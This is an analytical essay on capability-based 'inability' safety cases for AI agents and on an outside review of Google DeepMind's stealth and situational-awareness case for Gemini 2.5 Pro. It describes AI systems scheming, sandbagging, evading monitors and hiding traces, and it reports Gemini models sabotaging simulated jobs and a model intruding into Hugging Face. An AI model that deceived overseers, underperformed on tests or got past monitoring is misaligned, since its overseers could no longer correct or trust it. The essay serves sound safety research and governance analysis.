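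To support the claim, a red team (people who play the attacker) works out how users or the AI itself might cause the outcome if nothing restricted them. The team then designs safe proxy tasks that the AI would need to be able to complete to carry out these plans. For example, to survive on the internet by earning money, an AI would need to be able to open an account on an online marketplace for piecework. If the AI fails even after training on human demonstrations, the developer concludes that it could not carry out the plan.

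The developer must also argue that the training would have brought out the skill, that the AI won't acquire it later, and that users won't think of much better plans than the red team did. Clymer and colleagues recommend leaving a margin of safety, because people often find ways to make a model more capable after its release. If the AI can do only an easy version of a task, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and the real task.

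They illustrate the argument with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk, so the diamond is safe even without a lock. In a control argument, which relies on restrictions, the robber is capable but in jail. However, an infant who cannot take a diamond from a drawer across the room can still swallow one left in its cot, so the inability argument works only if nobody would realistically leave a diamond there.

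Ideas of what is realistic have changed. In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues judged that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable of achieving unacceptable outcomes" anywhere they might plausibly end up. That was reasonable when few companies let a model act on live systems. Companies have since connected agents to production databases and payment systems, so the same model could have met the definition in 2024 and fail it now. Clymer and colleagues had in mind very large harms, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Deleting one company's accounts would not count, but sending a faulty file to millions of computers might.

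Engineers in other industries usually limit their safety claims to a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, quotes a standard definition in which a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a reactor on one site would not cover the same reactor on a fault line. Clymer and colleagues follow this practice in their wider method. A developer using it first describes the whole deployment, including the people and other software in it, and later considers how several AI systems might cause harm together. Their inability argument can leave out the details of the deployment only because it claims that no realistic deployment would change its conclusion.

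### Unable to scheme, or unable to do harm

Balesni and colleagues are concerned with scheming, by which they mean the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They break down the probability that a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

If the factors were 10%, 20% and 5%, their product would be 0.1%. Balesni and colleagues warn that real estimates would very likely be miscalibrated, but the breakdown separates two inability arguments. A developer can argue that the model cannot scheme, which makes P(can scheme) small, or that it could not do serious harm even if it schemed, which makes P(causes harm, if it schemes) small.

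The argument about scheming may hold for a weak agent with broad access while the argument about harm fails. The agent probably can't scheme, because it would have to realise that its overseers could stop it from getting what it wants, and then play along with them, evade them or change their minds. But the formula counts only harm done through scheming, so the probability it gives would stay the same even if the agent with the administrator's password deleted every account in plain view.

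Balesni and colleagues recognise the gap. They list as a separate assumption that a model incapable of scheming is very unlikely to cause the outcomes they are worried about, and they write that a comprehensive safety case should cover less capable models that do harm without scheming. They suggest that misalignment "might be easily detected and corrected" if a model cannot hide its aims. This is true of harm that builds up slowly, but a payment may clear before anyone detects the misalignment.

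The argument about harm depends more directly on an agent's surroundings. According to Balesni and colleagues, a developer can make it for every setting or only for a particular deployment. In their example, a model with superhuman persuasion skills could not use them if it only sorted items into categories and had no space to write out its reasoning. The setting makes a highly skilled model harmless, and by the same logic a different setting could make a less skilled one dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument, that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". Whether an attempt to delete a database succeeds can depend on the agent's permissions, so this version also needs a description of the deployment.

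Balesni and colleagues warn against arguing that a model is safe because it lacks some affordance, since a highly autonomous system might acquire the affordance without its operator intending it. A weak agent is less likely to acquire the affordance on its own, but an operator may give it one.

### The template for cyber risk

The most detailed published version of this argument is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with hacking. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote it jointly for the AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break that claim into parts specific enough to test.

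The argument begins with descriptions of how harm could occur, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI helps someone with technical training but no hacking expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Testers then choose exercises that stand in for the real work, such as contests in which the player must extract hidden text from a deliberately flawed system. The argument succeeds if the AI cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level. Developers need to test only the easiest routes to harm, because a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

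The template covers attacks that resemble past ones. Goemans and colleagues think testing may not be able to rule out new kinds of attack, so they want developers to watch for these after release and revise the safety case if any appear.

In all these scenarios the attackers are people outside the system they want to harm. Goemans and colleagues leave loss of control over AI to a separate safety case, so their template does not cover a misaligned agent that already has a login. They ask developers to specify how the model will be deployed, including whether the release is gradual or worldwide and whether the public can download the model. These details don't cover what users then connect the model to.

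The rule about testing the easiest routes would work well for agents if developers applied it to them. The easiest way for an agent to delete a company's accounts is to have permission to delete them, so the matching test would be a routine administrative task. Almost any agent a company would want to use for the job would pass. The developer could then no longer argue that the agent is too weak to cause this harm, and would have to argue from permissions, backups and approvals instead.

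The AI Security Institute considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities. It thinks confidence should fall as test results approach the thresholds, partly because a system might be unsafe even below them. This reasoning would justify the most confidence for weak agents, which score far below the thresholds. But broad access can make an agent dangerous however far below them it scores, so the argument can fail for weak agents too.

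### How companies use capability thresholds

A capability threshold turns the inability argument into a rule about when a developer must add safeguards. Clymer and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind an early Anthropic standard, which is that AI systems are probably safe if they cannot copy themselves across the internet unaided, or if the company has secured the models and monitors them well enough. Under such a rule, a developer does not need those safeguards if its model is weak enough. An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

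Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and was still listed as the current version on 2 December, takes more account of a system's surroundings. Its table of thresholds is headed "Capability or usage threshold". One of the four entries, on misalignment, covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of subterfuge and of pursuing goals on their own. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

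All of these conditions must hold. The threshold would exclude a highly skilled model with no access to anything important and a very weak one with access to everything. "Moderate" is not a high bar, though, and some cheap agents may reach it before long. Even then, the threshold would not cover an agent that could cause a billion dollars of damage without making a global catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes the policy as dealing only with the most severe harms and handles other harms separately.

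Anthropic expects the misalignment threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors, and later in government and other high-stakes settings. A developer's first argument for safety at this threshold may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add access restrictions, monitoring and evidence about a model's tendencies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already combines these kinds of evidence. The report makes eight claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

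OpenAI's thresholds depend more purely on skill. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as enough to open up unprecedented new ones. At the time, OpenAI was still researching how to assess long-range autonomy and sandbagging. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model with High cyber capability probably needs safeguards against misalignment, but only when OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. How a model is deployed therefore matters only after it has crossed the skill threshold.

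OpenAI first rated a model Critical in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026. It judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI thus assumes good tools and access when assessing the danger from a skilled model, which is the cautious choice. Its framework has no matching category for an unskilled model with unusually good access.

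OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, includes three exploratory tiers for loss of control. A model in the lowest tier can reliably finish complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations when prompted to. A model in the middle tier works about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection. A model in the highest tier surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control.

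OpenAI defines the tiers by autonomy, deception and the potential for unauthorised action, so an agent in the lowest tier stays there whether it drafts emails or pays suppliers. But OpenAI also promises in the framework to adapt its safeguards to how a model is deployed, and to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding. A customer giving an agent authority over payments could be one of those conditions, if OpenAI foresees it and finds out that it has happened.

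Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds to trigger stronger security and deployment controls, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The company used the inability argument in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot scheme. The MAIAM paper criticises all three companies' frameworks for including little about who may obtain a capability after release.

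Some laws use criteria even further removed from an agent's surroundings. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is easier to check than a model's skill, but it is only a proxy for skill, and a small model with extensive access to its environment will fall far below the threshold.

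### The case for testing skill

There is a strong case for capability thresholds, even though they leave out much of what an agent can reach. A developer can measure a model's skill before release, and the model keeps that skill in every deployment. It is much harder for the developer to know how the model will be deployed. Thousands of operators may use one model, most of them after the developer has finished testing, and each can change the agent's permissions in a few minutes. Operators, like Colonial Pipeline, may not even know which permissions they have granted. If the public can download the model, the developer cannot withdraw it when someone uses it recklessly. A model that lacked the skill to cause a catastrophe in any deployment would be safe however incompetently operators deployed it.

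Causing harm that lasts, or that people are trying to stop, also takes skill almost by definition. The agent has to plan, notice when something has gone wrong and find another way, as Mythos 5 did during its intrusion. An agent that cannot do these things probably cannot stop its operator from switching it off. Low skill is therefore good evidence that an agent will not cause the worst outcomes, in which people permanently lose control of AI.

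Capability may also be a reasonable guide to factors that developers cannot measure directly. Redwood Research expects more capable AIs to get more access and to be more likely to have dangerous aims. An AI that can do more reasoning out of sight is more likely to be seriously misaligned without anyone noticing or training it out. Redwood Research guesses that AIs able to triple the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover, if their developer made no special effort to prevent one. Its guess is 5% for AIs that speed up research tenfold and 25% for those that can fully automate it. These are rough personal estimates, but they imply a hundredfold increase in risk from the first group to the last. If they are even roughly right, a safety team with limited time should spend most of it on the strongest models.

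With a threshold, a developer also commits to a level of caution before it knows which model will cross the threshold. Without one, it would have to choose that level when a finished model is waiting and every week of delay costs money. Developers can also apply thresholds cautiously. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

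Finally, large companies already have some careless or resentful employees with powerful logins, and they use backups, approvals and audits partly for that reason. A weak agent that misbehaves poses a similar problem, whereas a highly skilled one could defeat precautions that have worked for decades. A safety policy for advanced AI might sensibly concentrate on highly skilled agents and leave weak ones to ordinary security.

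This last point is weaker than it looks, because copies of one agent may all misbehave at the same time, which a company's resentful clerks are unlikely to do. A company may also give an agent access before adapting its approval process to something that works at night and never gets tired.

A more basic difficulty with the argument from unknown deployments is that a developer who does not know where a model will run does not know the easiest setting in which it could do harm, and so cannot know how much skill the harm requires. Testing the model's skill is sensible because the developer can measure it, but the test does not show how much skill would be enough. The developer can either limit the deployments it permits or show that the harm would take considerable skill even with the best access any operator is likely to grant. It is plausible that causing human extinction would take that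 much skill, but implausible that causing the loss of a customer database would.

### Why the capability argument is weakening

Anthropic's staff found the capability argument insufficient when they assessed the risks from Claude Opus 4, a model the company released in May 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. The staff were moderately confident that it had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They found these two claims reassuring but not "sufficient on their own" to support the conclusion, so they also analysed the most important routes to harm one by one.

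*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains that the team originally hoped to make three largely independent arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it would not want to, and that the company would stop it if it tried. Independence would have been valuable because, if each argument had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be only one in a thousand.

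None of the three arguments was strong enough. Bowman thought the argument from aims almost worked, but could not rule out rare failures in which something in the context made the model depart from its normal behaviour. No leading company had all the monitoring it would need for a compelling argument from control. The argument from capability was "getting pretty dubious for simple forms of sabotage". Bowman said the model could do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody was monitoring it or trying to stop it.

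Bowman's remark suggests that simple sabotage needs much less skill than complex, hidden sabotage. It does not directly show that weak models are dangerous, because it was about a leading model that had become too capable for the argument to apply. By late 2026, a developer could also call a model as capable as Opus 4 weak, even though Anthropic's staff had doubted that Opus 4's limitations made it safe.

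The team replaced its three arguments with nine representative routes to catastrophe and a few dozen smaller claims. The work took about six months, and much of it was asking people across the company who would notice if the model did something odd, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. Bowman mentioned a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking. It mattered for two or three of the nine routes, and no test of the model's skill would have found it. METR and a separate team inside Anthropic reviewed the report and disagreed with some of its reasoning, but accepted its conclusion about the level of risk.

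OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to an account by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). When a developer decides which models to monitor based on how capable it thinks they are, underestimating a model removes the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake.

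Monitoring costs money, so it is hard to avoid choosing which agents to monitor. OpenAI's new system checks every piece of text its strongest models produce and uses about 20% more computing power. Few businesses would pay that for every cheap agent they run. They could choose based on the damage each agent could do as well as its skill, and would then monitor an agent that can pay suppliers before a stronger one that only drafts emails.

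OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at tasks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out OpenAI's safeguards according to where a model runs. Research models stay in isolated environments, models in internal use are closely monitored, and released models need protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

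### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the leading companies were also arguing about how to measure skill, a dispute that grew out of proposals to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. None of these factors is a measure of skill, but a rule about when to slow down has to be based on something measurable.

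On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the N tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, which means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing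 among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity has several advantages as a basis for an agreement. It is a single number, it takes little compute to measure, and it doesn't require new tests each time models master the old ones. It also changes smoothly as models improve, so companies could set a limit in advance and see when they are approaching it.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since this can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text.

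Kaplan's objection is especially serious for agents. Much of an agent's practical skill lies in using tools, recovering from errors and keeping to a task for hours, and two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in all of these. OpenAI's proposal is meant for AI that surpasses people, so it can't fairly be criticised for ignoring weak agents. But perplexity is limited as a general measure of danger because it does not change when an operator gives the model an administrator's password. A better measure of skill, such as success on long and realistic tasks, would answer much of Kaplan's criticism, but it would have the same limitation unless the test gave the agent the access it would have in use.

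## Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

An argument that a model is too weak to cause harm is easiest to judge when its developer has written it down for a specific model. Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, which concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading model at the time, but it would look weak beside the models of late 2026.

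Barrett and colleagues reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (27 April 2026). Their main objection is that a deployment can give a model the information and access that Google DeepMind assumed it would need its own skills to obtain. If they are right, the model could fail every test of those skills and still be able to do severe harm.

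### The argument

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) restates the argument for a later model and defines the two skills the argument depends on. Situational awareness is the "ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting". Stealth is the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". A model would need both to avoid being caught, just as an embezzling bookkeeper must know that auditors are coming and what they check, and also be able to cover the gap in the books.

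Phuong and colleagues require only "basic" situational awareness for severe harm, but they require stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. They get the second requirement from a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight, they argue, has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for. An AI under comparable oversight would therefore have to be as stealthy as those people. The argument runs as follows:

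1. To cause severe harm in a given deployment, a misaligned AI needs both basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm in that deployment, even if it is misaligned.

The safety case has two premises. The first is that a model can cause severe harm only if it has both basic situational awareness and top human-level stealth. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, from which it follows that the model cannot cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues considered three kinds of harm: sabotage of code, of research and of people's decisions.

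This structure gives the argument some protection against bad tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stealth tests have missed a real skill and a 20% chance that the awareness tests have. If harm needs both skills, the conclusion is wrong only if both sets of tests have missed a skill. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, if the errors are independent. If either skill were enough for harm, an error in either set would make the conclusion wrong, and the chance would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. The 2% figure therefore depends on the first premise, that harm needs both skills. It also depends on independence, which is doubtful because a model that deliberately did badly on one set of tests would probably do so on the other.

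### The tests and the scores

Google DeepMind used five tests of stealth. In one, the model must hide traces of something it did, and in another it must get prohibited content past an automated monitor. In a third, the model works as a customer support agent and can close more tickets by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. The fourth involves a pattern of oversight, and the fifth involves influence over people's decisions.

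The awareness tests often require a model to realise that it can give itself more resources. In "Max Tokens", a setting severely limits how much text the agent can produce at a time, and its task needs a longer answer. The agent succeeds only if it notices the limit and changes its own settings. Google counts eleven of these tests. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, counted seven in its comparison of developers' tests, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It also noted that the tests measure capability rather than propensity, as an inability argument requires, and that Google DeepMind had released them for others to use.

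According to the safety case, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed the awareness tests. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the models Google DeepMind tested swayed people's decisions without being detected 35% to 56% of the time.

Google later reported results for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Given 50 attempts at each test, an early version solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests that Google scored. It did better than the Gemini 2.5 models on two awareness tests and much worse on the one about patterns of oversight, but Google judged its performance broadly similar to theirs. Google reported further gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro but still found it too inconsistent to reach Google's threshold, according to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, so these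 scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers came from the AI Governance Taskforce run by Arcadia Impact, from City St George's, University of London, and from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' safety practices. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, about four person-months in total. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the meaning of the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

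The six reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method from the engineering of safety-critical systems. A safety case in this method consists of claims, the arguments for them and the evidence behind the arguments. Reviewers look for "defeaters", which are doubts that would undermine a claim if justified. The case is complete when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Each of the six first read the paper alone to avoid simply adopting the others' opinions. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of developers who would like to show that it is safe.

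The reviewers, Barrett and colleagues, also called the tests thoughtful and the argument unusually explicit by industry standards. That explicitness let them see where the problems were.

The reviewers first noticed that the main claim was broader than the argument for it. The claim in the paper's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This covers any harm from misalignment, including harm the model does in plain view, but most of the text is about scheming. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind chose the broad wording deliberately, because it assumed oversight would stop severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

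The claim also refers to "deployment Y", which Google DeepMind describes only as internal. That could mean a research laboratory or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes a web browser and a phone operating system that billions of people use. In a small research group where a scientist reads everything the model writes, the model may well need both skills to do severe harm, but in a team that sends software to billions of devices, one bad change might be enough. The first premise could therefore be true of one deployment and false of the other, and nobody can check it until the developer specifies which one it means.

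### What the deployment can supply

A model needs situational awareness to find out where it is, what it can reach and who is watching. But operators routinely tell an agent much of this, because it works better with this information. The prompt may describe the company's systems, a memory file may hold what the agent learned last week, and the agent's account may already have wide privileges. Barrett and colleagues argue that a model without situational awareness could still cause harm in this setting, because the deployment already provides what the model would otherwise need situational awareness to obtain.

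Suppose a harm requires 10 units of knowledge about the deployment. A model that can discover only 3 on its own fails the tests by a wide margin. If its prompt and memory supply another 8, it has 11, but its test score is the same. Each test was a single session, so the tests would also miss awareness that builds up in an agent's memory over many sessions.

The deployment can also lower the amount of stealth an agent needs, which depends on how well people are watching it. One of the reviewers' first concerns was that an AI doesn't need stealth where there is no effective monitoring. For example, the agent with the administrator's password can delete every account without stealth if nobody has to approve its deletions. It also needs very little awareness, because the IT department has told it what it is there to do and given it the means.

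Google DeepMind's safety case depends on human oversight, although Phuong and colleagues presented it as an inability argument, which should not rely on restrictions around the model. They set the required level of stealth by assuming that people would oversee the AI about as well as they oversee employees, but the tests did not examine that oversight.

The comparison with employees assumes that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that companies watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch staff, and that agents are similar enough to people for the same oversight to work on them. The diagram cited "threat modelling and examples" for the first assumption, but the reviewers found only a short passage asserting it. The second is doubtful because companies use agents partly to save the time that close supervision would take. The third is doubtful because an agent works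 faster than a person and can produce more than anyone has time to read.

The claim that severe harm requires situational awareness also had less support than it appeared to. Phuong and colleagues described it as expert consensus and cited two works. The reviewers thought that both works showed awareness matters for deliberate scheming, but that neither showed how much awareness severe harm requires. One of the two, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that need no situational awareness, such as a model that learns to exploit flaws in how its trainers reward it.

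The low test scores support the conclusion only if the first premise is true. If a model needs stealth to cause severe harm, then a model that fails the stealth test cannot cause it. Without that premise, failing the test shows only that the model is not very stealthy. Gemini 2.5 Pro may still be harmless, and the reviewers do not claim to have shown that it would cause a disaster. But there would have to be another reason to think it harmless, and better test results could not provide one.

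Barrett and colleagues recommend that the developer show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, instead of at least one of them. They reason that a stealthy model without awareness could get the information it needs from its prompt, while an aware model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight, or could act openly if the people around it approved. Showing that the model lacks both skills would strengthen the case but would not make it sound for every deployment, because such a model can still do severe harm if its surroundings supply the information and nobody checks its work. The reviewers also suggest that the developer either justify the required skill levels against a description of the actual deployment or make a narrower claim, and this addresses the problem better.

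### The counterexamples

The reviewers tested the first premise against past incidents. Their two main counterexamples are the 2024 CrowdStrike update and the 2012 Knight Capital software installation. In both, somebody made one bad change that ordinary checks missed. The losses were enormous, and causing them took no stealth, let alone exceptional stealth.

Knight Capital is the weaker example because it cannot refute a claim about severe harm as the reviewers define it. Its loss was less than half their $1 billion threshold, and nobody died.

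The CrowdStrike outage does pass the threshold for severe harm. The reviewers cite an estimate of losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and the American losses were larger. They use the outage to dispute a supporting claim in Google DeepMind's diagram, that people "subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". Taken literally, this claim is refuted by a single counterexample, and CrowdStrike's engineers provide one, since they caused severe harm while working under a software company's normal checks.

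Google DeepMind could reply that its comparison with employees is about sabotage, not accidents. A saboteur would have had to recognise which change would be disastrous, but the accident shows that the checks would not necessarily have stopped one. "Top human-level" stealth looks like too high a requirement for a position of this kind, since a change can get through with no stealth at all.

Barrett and colleagues mention a third case only in passing, though it may be the most relevant because it involved a person acting deliberately. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion closing huge unauthorised positions that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up. The loss was far above the reviewers' threshold, and it happened at a large bank with ordinary oversight. Kerviel had hidden his positions with fictitious trades, and he knew the bank's checks from an earlier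 job there. The case counts against the claim that oversight stops insiders, but it gives some support to the idea that a deliberate insider needs awareness and stealth. It is debatable whether his stealth was "top human-level". The reviewers think it was not, and a junior trader is hardly the adversary that phrase suggests.

None of these cases involved an AI agent, and only Kerviel had an aim his employer would have opposed. They are much better evidence of what oversight misses than of what a misaligned model would do.

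The safety case's claim can be read broadly or narrowly. The broad version, that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, is hard to defend because the CrowdStrike outage shows a route to severe harm that needs no concealment. The narrow version, that the model could not cause severe harm *by scheming*, is easier to defend. Scheming is covert by definition, so it almost trivially requires some stealth, though not necessarily as much as the best humans have. But the narrow version does not cover an agent that simply uses the access it has, so Google DeepMind would need a separate argument for a weak agent with broad access.

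### How much the tests show

Even if the first premise were true, the tests would still have to show that the model lacks the skills in deployment, and the reviewers thought the tests were only weak evidence of this. They relied on the idea from confirmation theory that evidence supports a claim to the extent that one would expect to see it if the claim were true but not if the claim were false.

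An invented example shows how much this can weaken the evidence from a good test result. Suppose we start out 70% confident that a model lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment, and that a model without it fails the stealth tests 95% of the time. If a model with that stealth would fail only 5% of the time, a failure raises our confidence to about 98%. But if it would fail 60% of the time, because the tests are narrow or concealment is easier in deployment, a failure raises our confidence only to about 79%.

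Barrett and colleagues gave their verdicts on Google DeepMind's tests in words rather than numbers, because any figures would have been highly subjective. They judged that the stealth tests moderately confirm that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth on those particular tasks, but only weakly confirm that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. The two people who did the exercise found the process valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". Still, the reasons they gave for the verdicts are specific enough to judge separately.

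One reason is that the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven awareness tests follow the same pattern as "Max Tokens", in which the model has to realise that it cannot finish its task without changing a configuration file. The other two each test something else, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it gives up easily or uses tools poorly, which would not show that it is unaware of its situation.

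The stealth tests have a similar problem. The reviewers found only two of the five really informative, those on concealing traces and getting past a monitor. A model could do badly at the customer support task because it plans poorly, and the test of influence over decisions measures persuasion more than concealment. The two informative tests still provide some evidence, because a model with robust and transferable stealth ought to have done much better on them than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

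Another difficulty, as the reviewers rightly point out, is that the safety case does not prove the model wasn't sandbagging. But a weak model is unlikely to be able to sandbag, and a model that could do so would already have much of the awareness in question.

The reviewers write that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence by direct testing would require about three billion trials without a failure. Google DeepMind ran fifty attempts at each of sixteen tests, or 800 in total. The comparison is rough, because Google DeepMind was measuring skill rather than counting accidents, and one in a billion is a severe standard for office software, which CrowdStrike's update process plainly did not meet. Still, no realistic number of extra tests would close the gap,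 and engineers in other industries combine testing with other evidence, such as analysis of the design and checks on the organisation that built the system.

### Google DeepMind's side

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already raised many of these doubts in their paper, which listed reasons the safety case might fail. A model might have a narrow superhuman skill, for example in coding, that let it do harm its overseers could not understand. It might act too fast for them or have more opportunities to do harm than an employee does. Companies might oversee AI less closely than they oversee people, to save money or because there is too much AI-written code to review. The tests might be too hard or too specific, and better supporting software might later bring out skills the tests had missed. The human scores used for comparison were few and noisy, and Phuong and colleagues advised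 taking them "with a pinch of salt".

Google DeepMind listed the defeaters itself, so it would be unfair to say the review exposed hidden faults. The reviewers mainly added that a deployment can give a model situational awareness and reduce its need for stealth. They also objected that Google DeepMind judged the safety case would hold for the near future despite the defeaters, without estimating how likely each was or explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable.

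The paper's purpose is also uncertain. The reviewers applied the standards appropriate to a release decision, but could not establish that Google DeepMind had used the paper to make one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which summarises the model's testing, does cite the safety case. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, describes its misalignment thresholds as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and does not tie them to explicit criteria for accepting risk.

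If the paper was research, some of the criticism is too harsh. The reviewers complained that it lacked a log of hazards and a plan for maintaining the case throughout the product's life, but nobody expects either in a research paper. Their objection to the first premise concerns the reasoning, so it is equally strong whether or not anyone relied on that reasoning.

Google did rely on the inability argument later that year, after outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's own experts agreed that this might affect users in rare situations in real agentic deployments, but they judged severe real-world harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The testers also found the model unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe on its own by sabotaging AI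 research inside Google. That finding is reassuring about Google's internal use of the model, but it does not cover a customer who gives the model control of a payment system.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), revised ten days before the date on the review, gives stealth and situational awareness a more formal role. It introduces a "tracked" level of these skills, at which risks from misalignment may begin to arise. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically assesses its risk, considering the model's tendencies, the company's defences and high-risk uses inside Google. Possible safeguards include "limiting affordances". Google also tries to test models with suitable supporting software, to judge the systems that people are likely to build with them. This partly answers the complaint that the original tests examined little more than the model.

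Google's policy treats a model below every critical level as an acceptable risk because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. Google defines these levels as the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm by the main routes the company can foresee. As the reviewers objected, that minimum depends on what the deployment gives the model. The policy would consider limits on an agent's access only after the agent had shown enough skill, so it would not prompt anyone to examine a weak agent's access. Google's other safety practices, which cover risks outside the policy, may catch some of these cases.

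*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, an automated system that tests how models tend to behave by placing them in simulated jobs and watching for sabotage. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated tester actively tried to provoke them. The Gemini 3 models showed more reasoning related to scheming than the Gemini 2.5 models did. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the scenarios were built to look for misbehaviour, or lower, because the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and usually behaved better when they did. But they are high enough that a safety argument for an agent with wide access could not simply assume good behaviour.

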